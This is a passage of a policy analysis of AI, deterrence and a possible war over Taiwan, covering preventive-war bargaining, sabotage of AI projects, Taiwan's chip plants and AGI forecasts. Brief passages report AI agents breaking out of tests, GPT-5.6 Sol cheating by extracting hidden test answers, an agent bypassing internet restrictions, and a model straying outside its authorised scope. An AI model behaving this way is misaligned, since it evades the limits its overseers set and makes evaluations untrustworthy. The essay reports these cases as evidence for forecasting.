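6. The demand is limited to leaving Taiwan alone. American officials do not also demand that China disarm or stop developing AI, since success in deterring an invasion would be no evidence that such demands would work.

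7. Beijing remains safe if it holds back. American policy still opposes unilateral changes by either side of the strait after American AI has improved, and the United States does not build forces that could disarm China. Beijing could count interceptors in orbit and look for sensors on the seabed. It could not count copies of a program that finds mobile launchers, so on that point it would have to take Washington's word.

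## What China might do before the advantage arrives

In 1941 Japanese naval planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American fleet. They expected the figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944, because American shipyards were building much faster than Japan's could. That summer the United States also cut off Japan's oil. Few Japanese leaders were confident of winning a long war, but they thought their chances would get worse with every year they waited, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor.

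A preventive attack is one that a country makes because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way, a view that James Fearon cites in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) when explaining why such wars happen. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan expected American shipbuilding to shift the naval balance against it. If China came to see American AI the same way, the prospect of an American advantage could cause the war that the United States hoped to deter.

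### The promise Washington cannot make

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that agree about who would win should both prefer a settlement that gives each side what it would have won by fighting. Fearon showed that they can fail to reach one when one side is getting stronger. The United States could promise to treat China generously once American AI had matured, but nobody could make it keep the promise, and by then it would be strong enough to demand more. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that it can lead to war when the shift in power is both large and rapid, because the rising country then cannot concede enough now to make up for what its rival expects to lose later.

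Suppose China and the United States are dividing something worth 100 in each period, such as influence over East Asia. A war would do China damage worth 10 a period. Fighting now would win China 50 a period on average, but fighting after the United States had its AI advantage would win it only 20. Let w be the weight Beijing gives to all later periods together, compared with the present one.

Fighting now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 in every period, or 40 + 40w in total. If China waits, the most the United States can give it in the present period is everything, 100. Later the United States will concede only what a war would win China, which is 20 − 10 = 10 a period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 10w, and China prefers war if

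40 + 40w > 100 + 10w,

which is true whenever w is greater than 2. A Chinese government that gave the future more than twice the weight of the present would fight even if Washington offered it everything for now. Any real offer would be much smaller. If the United States offered 50, China would prefer war once w passed one-third.

If American AI reduced China's prospects only from 50 to 45, waiting would be worth up to 100 + 35w, and war would be better for China only if the future mattered more than 12 times as much as the present. The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If China's prospects still fell to 20, but in six steps of 5, one each period, the United States could make up for each small loss with a concession in that period. China would again have no reason to fight unless w was above 12.

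This reasoning underlies the distinction Pruet and colleagues draw between gradual and abrupt gains from AI. In their two-nation scenario, the follower is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, and the follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. China, by contrast, is only six to nine months behind in models and may expect to catch up, which gives it a better reason to wait. "Spiky" AI, which is much better at some tasks than others, would fall somewhere between the gradual and abrupt cases. If a sudden jump in American hacking skill reduced China's prospects from 50 to 40, war would look better once w passed 6.

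### How nuclear weapons change the calculation

Nuclear weapons greatly increase the expected losses from war. If fighting carried a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange in which China would lose 700 a period, China's expected losses from war would rise by 35, from 10 to 45. Fighting now would then be worth only 5 a period. A later war would be worse for China than getting nothing, so the United States would not have to concede anything later. China would still prefer to wait unless w was above 19.

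| What war wins China now | What war wins China later | Cost of war | War looks better than waiting if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 20 | 45 | 19 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 or more | never |

Nuclear weapons would also protect much of what China has after the United States pulled ahead. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, but it can accept enough risk to make an invasion unattractive. If China's nuclear forces guaranteed it at least 40 a period in the example, waiting would always be better for China than fighting now, however strong American AI became.

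China's deterrent depends on its nuclear forces surviving, so the most dangerous belief the United States could create among China's leaders is that AI will soon find their submarines and mobile launchers. If they expected to lose their deterrent in 2030, they would have the same motive to act in 2029 whether or not they were right.

A related danger arises in a crisis, when each side fears that the other will strike first. Suppose a country would have a 60 per cent chance of winning if it struck first and 40 per cent if it struck second. By Fearon's 1995 formula, no peaceful bargain can hold if this 20-point difference is greater than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. AI-assisted hacking might increase the difference by letting the attacker shut down command networks. But Fearon's more recent chapter suggests that if both countries had such tools, neither could trust its own systems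 to work, and both might hesitate to start anything complicated.

### Sabotage instead of war

Instead of invading Taiwan, China could attack American AI projects directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the possibility of such attacks already restrains both countries. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any government that tries to gain dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project.

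Their ladder of attacks begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling. Missile strikes come next, though they think these would probably be unnecessary, and a wider conflict comes last. For the threat to work, rivals must fear American dominance, see it coming, be able to stop it and prefer sabotage to war.

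Hendrycks and colleagues think China has reason to fear an American superintelligence project whether or not the United States can control the result. If the United States controlled a superintelligence, it could dictate to China, and if it lost control, the system could endanger everyone. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. Beijing may become more afraid as models improve, but the evidence does not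 show that it is afraid enough to attack now.

China would also need warning that the advantage was coming. Hendrycks and colleagues consider American AI companies easy to spy on, and suggest that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to get into most of them. Delaney expects progress to take months or years even if AI begins to improve itself, which would give China time to notice. But spies can find out how many chips a company is using without learning what its next model will be able to do. American intelligence was watching China's nuclear program in 1964 and still misjudged its first test. In August it concluded that China would probably not test a weapon before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October, using uranium instead of the plutonium American analysts had expected.

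False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed warnings. Suppose one in 20 American training runs is dangerous to China, and Chinese intelligence flags 90 per cent of the dangerous runs and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 runs, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. If China attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would be mistakes. Mazarr, who wrote an earlier critique with two RAND colleagues, warns of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other for a threshold that nobody can define.

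Defenders of MAIM argue that deterrence can work without a clear threshold. Delaney, who collects arguments from both sides, points out that Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft. China could also begin with small attacks and let Washington infer the limits. This argument is persuasive about deterrence, since an American president might slow AI development without knowing the exact limit. But a Chinese leader would still have to decide whether a particular training run justified an attack, and the argument does not help with that decision.

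Whether China could stop an American project is just as uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. Mazarr and colleagues reply that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. He adds that China could plant hidden code in an American model, or merely claim to have, which could make the Pentagon afraid to use the model.

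Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, as a precedent. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. An AI project might recover from an attack on a data centre in the same way, because its engineers would survive and copies of the model would probably exist elsewhere. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. A six-month delay would roughly cancel the current American lead, but the United States would still have far more computing power than China with which to rebuild it.

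The final premise, that sabotage would be preferable to war, depends on Washington as well as Beijing. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would fear dominance, a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down in response. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts.

His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. In some of those cases the American project would carry on in better-protected buildings, and in others there would be war. A strategy that succeeds one time in four and risks a confrontation between nuclear powers one time in six is not obviously better than the race it is meant to prevent, and Delaney does not claim that it is. He thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war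 would be, how likely people are to make superintelligence safe without a long pause, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

China would face a dilemma over how large an attack to make. Karl Mueller, in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that threats to punish small or deniable attacks are not very credible, so China could probably get away with slowing an American training run. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which would provide cover for hackers. But sabotage that American engineers mistake for bad luck will not deter them from trying again. An obvious attack would be a clearer warning, but it would also be much more likely to bring retaliation. MAIM needs attacks that are large enough to stop a project but small enough to avoid a war, and nobody knows whether any exist.

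### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before China. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a project because China could see it from space and would not wait for it to succeed. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more generally that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race.

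The argument starts from two beliefs held by people who favour a race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to attack it. The United States could avoid this only if China failed to notice the threat, if the project stayed secret despite its enormous size, or if China expected to win the race itself. But a China that failed to notice would not be well informed, and if China had a good chance of winning, the race would be a poor way to protect the United States.

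Winning the race would bring further dangers. A system able to defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if it escaped control, and racing would leave less time to prevent that. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could ignore Congress, the courts and the voters. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries would be better off if both held back.

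The argument is strong against anyone who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive, but weaker against someone who merely thinks it possible, because racing is much less dangerous than starting a war. Suppose that losing to a dominant rival would do a country 1,000 units of harm, and its government sees a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence brings dominance. The expected harm is 100 units, so a research programme that prevents it is worthwhile if its burden is equivalent to 40. An attack that also prevents it, but has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that would do 5,000 units of harm, is not worthwhile because its expected harm is 250. If the government raised its estimate of dominance to 50 per cent, the expected harm from losing would be 500 and both options would look worthwhile. Two uncertain governments could therefore race for years without a good reason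 to attack, and then both have one once their estimates rose far enough.

Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation depends on what a country would gain by racing while the other held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In what they call a trust dilemma, each would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A RAND study found that the race to AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma.

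The risk of losing control could decide which description is right. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a race between them is worth −5 to each, and holding back while the other races is worth −10. Racing alone is worth 15 if the winner keeps control of its AI and −30 if it does not. A government that put the risk of losing control at 5 per cent would value racing alone at about 13 and would race whatever its rival did. At a risk of 20 per cent, racing alone would be worth 6, and the government would hold back if it was at least 56 per cent sure that its rival would too.

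Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They argue that losing control of any technology powerful enough to win the race would be catastrophic. That is true, but if a loss of control is unlikely enough, both governments would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their tests, may have raised officials' estimates of the risk. An official who thinks better engineering can solve the problem could still reasonably favour a race.

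Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the trap also does not apply to most published American policy, since seeking a general technological lead over China does not require a crash programme to build superintelligence. However, Beijing may struggle to distinguish ordinary American technology policy from a bid for superintelligence, particularly when the same companies would carry out both.

### Warheads, espionage and faster AI

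China can protect itself in ways that carry less risk than an attack. It is already building more warheads and appears to be moving towards launch on warning. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could keep their missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Qinghai in western China, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow them.

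Espionage may be China's most attractive response, because it slows the decline in China's position without confronting anyone. Mueller thinks that if China expected to copy AGI and put it to better use, it might be content to let the United States get there first. Attacking American laboratories would then be self-defeating, because it would destroy work China hoped to steal. It could also expose the spies and hacked accounts supplying the information.

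Stronger protection against theft would lengthen the American lead and deny China dangerous technology, but it would also remove one of China's reasons not to sabotage American laboratories. In the earlier example, a China that can steal each new model might expect its prospects to fall from 50 to 45, while a China that cannot might expect them to fall to 20. The laboratories still need protection, because thieves other than the Chinese government could also steal the models, but officials should expect China to become more interested in sabotage if it is shut out.

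China could also speed up its own AI work by putting more money into chips and the companies already aiming at AGI. If it succeeded, the power shift would be smaller and China would have less reason to attack. But Washington might see this as a bid for dominance, and the commitment problem would then give the United States a reason to attack China. Mueller notes that a country that already had AGI might attack a rival to keep its monopoly.

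### Taiwan's chip plants

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips at its plants in Taiwan. In a 2001 book, the journalist Craig Addison called the island's chip industry a "silicon shield". He argued that China would not attack a place whose chips it needed, and that the United States would not let anyone else control them.

American export controls have weakened the first half of that argument. In November 2024 TSMC told Chinese customers that it would stop making their most advanced AI chips. China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, but it would now lose less of its AI industry in a war than the United States would.

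The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that this advantage is worth about 13 months. Suppose both would normally double their computing power every year. If the Taiwanese plants stopped for two years and American computing power stood still while China's kept doubling, the ratio would fall from 16 to 4. The American lead would shrink from four doublings to two, so the United States would lose half of its advantage, or six to seven months. If China's computing power doubled only once because it too lost imported parts, the United States would lose about three months. Neither estimate accounts for new plants elsewhere or the damage a war would do to China's economy.

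China would not need to capture the plants to have this effect. A blockade could stop the chips from leaving and keep out the natural gas used to generate the constant supply of electricity the plants need. Capturing the plants would be less useful, because they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the plants if China invaded, so that Beijing would gain nothing by seizing them. The threat might deter a government that wanted the chips, but it would be more of an incentive to one that mainly wanted to slow American AI, because destroying the plants would serve that aim.

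Powell's theory helps explain why Taiwan is so hard to bargain over. He found that war is harder to avoid when the thing in dispute affects each side's future power, as the Golan Heights did for Israel and Syria in 1967. A concession over Taiwan would affect who could build the best AI afterwards, which could make both governments less willing to give way.

TSMC is building plants in Arizona, which will gradually make the American lead in AI less dependent on Taiwan. China would then have less to gain from a blockade. The United States would also have one less reason to fight for Taiwan, although its alliances and its position in the western Pacific would still matter. Until those plants can replace Taiwanese production, China could probably do more damage to American AI by acting in the Taiwan Strait than by hacking data centres.

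### Making an attack less attractive

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely, whoever reaches it first. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Under the proposed strategy, the United States would make American AI companies and their infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

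Rideout would reduce what China could gain from sabotage. It would also make Washington less desperate to be first, since the United States could cope with a Chinese breakthrough. But protecting American data centres would not reassure Beijing about what the United States might do with the AI developed there. China would need its own rideout strategy, and the most important part would be making sure its nuclear forces could survive an attack.

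Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, addresses more of that fear. It combines resilience with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence gathering, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He concedes that the commitments would not be enough by themselves.

RAND's researchers and MAIM's proponents disagree most sharply about whether to protect data centres. RAND's Mazarr compares protected data centres to missile submarines, which kept the Cold War stable because neither side could destroy them all. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to missile defences, which Washington and Moscow limited by treaty in 1972 because each feared that the other would feel safe enough to attack. They want the United States and China to agree not to fortify their largest AI projects. Delaney concludes that someone who wants MAIM to work should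 not give AI companies the highest level of cybersecurity.

Both comparisons are partly right, because a data centre is like a submarine if its owner only wants to keep up and like a missile defence if its owner wants to dominate. As long as AI improves gradually, protecting data centres seems safer, because deliberately leaving them vulnerable would also help criminals and other governments. The case for leaving them vulnerable becomes serious only if a single project could soon give one country control over all the others, and by then it might be too late to negotiate about security.

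The United States might also consider attacking a Chinese AI project, as it considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept or join in action against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. Attacking Chinese AI laboratories today would be far riskier, because China now has nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

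Officials might choose quickly and badly if they believed they had only weeks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise about how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their advice also depended on how they defined AGI. The exercise cannot predict what a real president would do, but it suggests that belief in a decisive lead makes officials in each country more dangerous to the other.

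### Negotiation

Negotiators could address the commitment problem by slowing the shift in power, or by finding a way to enforce promises about how each country will use AI. Selling China more chips, for example, would reduce the gap. It would be more convincing than a promise about American behaviour in 2035, because China would have the chips, but it would also give away some of the advantage the United States hoped would deter China.

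An agreement to limit AI development would need inspection, and experts disagree about whether such inspection is possible. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose that leading governments and companies form an "AI cartel" with common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a project's code and report only whether it complied. Each government would have to trust the inspector, which its rival might have tampered with.

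American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing announced a new AI dialogue in September 2026. The agreement that Bessent described in November, on involving humans in military AI decisions, could make an accidental war less likely, for example if it kept either side from letting software order a strike. But it does not limit how powerful each country's AI becomes, so it does not address China's reason for a preventive attack.

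A promise between the United States and China not to attack each other's data centres would be a more relevant next step. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement about their nuclear facilities in 1988. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite fighting a war in 1999. American and Chinese officials could exchange similar lists of large data centres and check many of the entries by satellite. The lists would not show what the computers were doing, but they would make it harder for either government to excuse an attack as a mistake.

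## Planning on AI whose arrival date is unknown

How much the United States can rely on transformative AI to deter China depends on when it arrives, and forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to about 2050. A navy preparing for it to arrive in 2027 should buy very different ships from one preparing for about 2050.

### How far the forecasts disagree

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive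 before 2028.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. He is referring to AI powerful enough to overthrow a government. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for the military news site Defense One that experts say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because someone who thinks 2040 is the most likely date could agree with it.

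AI companies mostly announce targets. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also suggested that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the first AGI. Astra had solved nearly all of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, but the foundation replied that its closed puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world.

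The forecasting site Metaculus asks two questions about AGI. The first is about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass exams, hold a convincing conversation and learn an old video game. The second is about a system that also has to assemble a model car from instructions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

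| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers preferred to the best humans | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI that could overthrow a government | About 33% within a year |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
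| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Better than most professionals in every desk job | 2047 |
| Experts | Better than most professionals in every desk job | 2050 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could take over most research at OpenAI in 2028 while good lawyers still outperform it in 2040. But AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute means by AGI, so the forecasts for that milestone do conflict, by more than 20 years.

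The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its experts thought 80 per cent likely. Their median of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. But the institute ran its survey in April and May, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*, the same panel had earlier given a 23 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks.

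Forecasts can also change faster than any armed force can. *AI 2027* described superintelligence arriving in late 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that by January 2026 the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, had postponed its date to 2034. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced little change in August. By November, every author expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also inferred a speed-up from AI that even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance.

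These milestones differ, and good forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. People who expected slow progress have made large errors too. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But a shipbuilder needs orders years in advance and cannot start again each time the median forecast changes.

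### Why the measurements don't settle it

The most influential measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because its tests had too few long tasks.

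When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test to extract hidden answers. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. The resulting time horizon estimate depended heavily on which successes METR counted.

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement.

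A working year of about 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so models need between five and six more doublings to complete year-long tasks half the time. By simple extrapolation, they would get there in mid-2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if it takes seven months, roughly METR's average for 2019 to 2025.

The type of task makes an even bigger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tests, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. If those ratios still held, a model with a one-week horizon on METR's tests would have a horizon of about 20 weeks on easily checked software tasks and two or three days on ordinary company work.

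OpenAI's agents appear to do even worse in the company's own records. They completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments to train or test models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing.

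Naam has a good case against reading METR's chart as a measure of ordinary work, but his case for slow progress is weaker. In March the same agents completed 23 per cent of the shorter tasks and 13 per cent of the longer ones, so both rates at least doubled within the year. OpenAI warns that employees may change which tasks they delegate as the models improve. If they delegate harder tasks, the success rate will understate the progress.

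The evidence that moved many forecasts in November has weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and interviews to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. But the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

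Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said publishing it could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Other evidence also supports the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. If that is right, progress may slow again once reasoning models have produced most of the gains they can. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Inc. Russia reported that AISI's leaders, in a letter to the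 British prime minister on 30 November, warned of a sharp acceleration in 2027 but listed factors that could slow it, including shortages of computing power and training data.

None of these scores measures military capability, because the tests don't cover sensors, weapons or trained crews. The scores are most informative about cyber operations, because the tested tasks resemble the real work.

### Pauses and shelved models

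Forecasts based on technical trends can also be wrong because developers decide to pause training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

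OpenAI also abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Nobody could have predicted this from trends in benchmark scores. An armed force that had planned to build on the model would have had to wait for another, however capable it was.

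According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, OpenAI published safety documentation for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the shelving. A delay that short hardly matters to armed forces, which take years to field anything.

A longer pause would greatly affect the arrival date. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano wants companies to stop some of their work on capabilities until they can make it safe. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a pause long enough to prevent that. The overall chance falls to 42 per cent. Governments are more likely to act on a more frightening forecast, so a forecast of early arrival may help to prevent it.

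That has not happened yet. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, around the time METR found that the company had roughly doubled its speed. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the call.

### Three dates and a possible war

Transformative AI can help deter an attack on Taiwan only if it is developed, and armed forces field systems built on it, early enough for Beijing to take notice before a crisis. Fielding those systems will take additional time after the AI exists, for the reasons that slowed Project Maven and Replicator.

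American discussion of the third date usually centres on 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan could materialise within six years. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade that year or in any other. The Pentagon's warning about 2027 also concerns readiness.

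The 2027 date is a deadline for Chinese generals to have their forces ready for an invasion, and they could miss it. In January 2026 Beijing announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, after removing several others, which probably made an invasion harder to plan. But if the generals meet the deadline, their forces will still be ready in 2028 and for years afterwards, so 2027 may be the start of a dangerous period rather than its peak. An American plan that relies on AI from 2032 needs another way to deter China during the five years before that.

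*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, argues that AI forecasters neglect the possibility of a war over Taiwan before transformative AI arrives, and that most of them assume any war with China would be about AI. The essay points out that China is building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries, and that Xi may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime, whatever happens in AI. It quotes odds from Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, of about 22 per cent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. Such odds are a rough guide at best, and the essay describes the first figure as a little high.

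The essay appeared when some of the *AI 2027* forecasters expected superintelligence in the 2030s, and it acknowledges that its argument is weaker for anyone who expects superintelligence sooner. November's forecasts therefore weaken its prediction about whether AI or war comes first, but they are much less useful as a guide to deterrence, which depends on fielded forces. If the AI arrived at the end of 2027 and armed forces needed four years to put it to use, they could not use it until the end of 2031. Manifold's odds imply a more than one-in-three chance that China would have invaded by then.

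Suppose transformative AI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2028, a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2032 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2045. If fielding it takes four years, American forces would have it in 2032, 2036 or 2049. The chance that they have it in time would be zero for a crisis in 2030, 25 per cent for one in 2034 and 50 per cent for one in 2038.

| Fielding delay | Crisis in 2030 | Crisis in 2034 | Crisis in 2038 |
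|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 years | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 7 years | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 11 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row might describe a cyber tool and the last a large submarine. For a crisis in 2034, cutting the delay from four years to one doubles the chance that the forces are ready. To get the same result with a four-year delay, the chance that AI arrives in 2028 would have to double, from 25 to 50 per cent. For a crisis in 2030, a better forecast would not help, because even if it were certain that AI would arrive in 2028, with a four-year delay the forces would be ready two years too late.

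The Pentagon can shorten the delay but has little influence over the arrival date, so it would do better to spend its effort on data, testing and training than on working out which forecaster is right.

The example treats the three dates as independent, which they aren't. Very capable AI might speed up its own adoption. A war could delay AI by cutting off Taiwanese chips, and the essay cites an estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Expectations about AI could also bring the crisis forward. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* suggests that if Beijing expects AGI within a few years, it may think controlling Taiwan's chip plants is worth a global depression.

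### Two ways to be wrong

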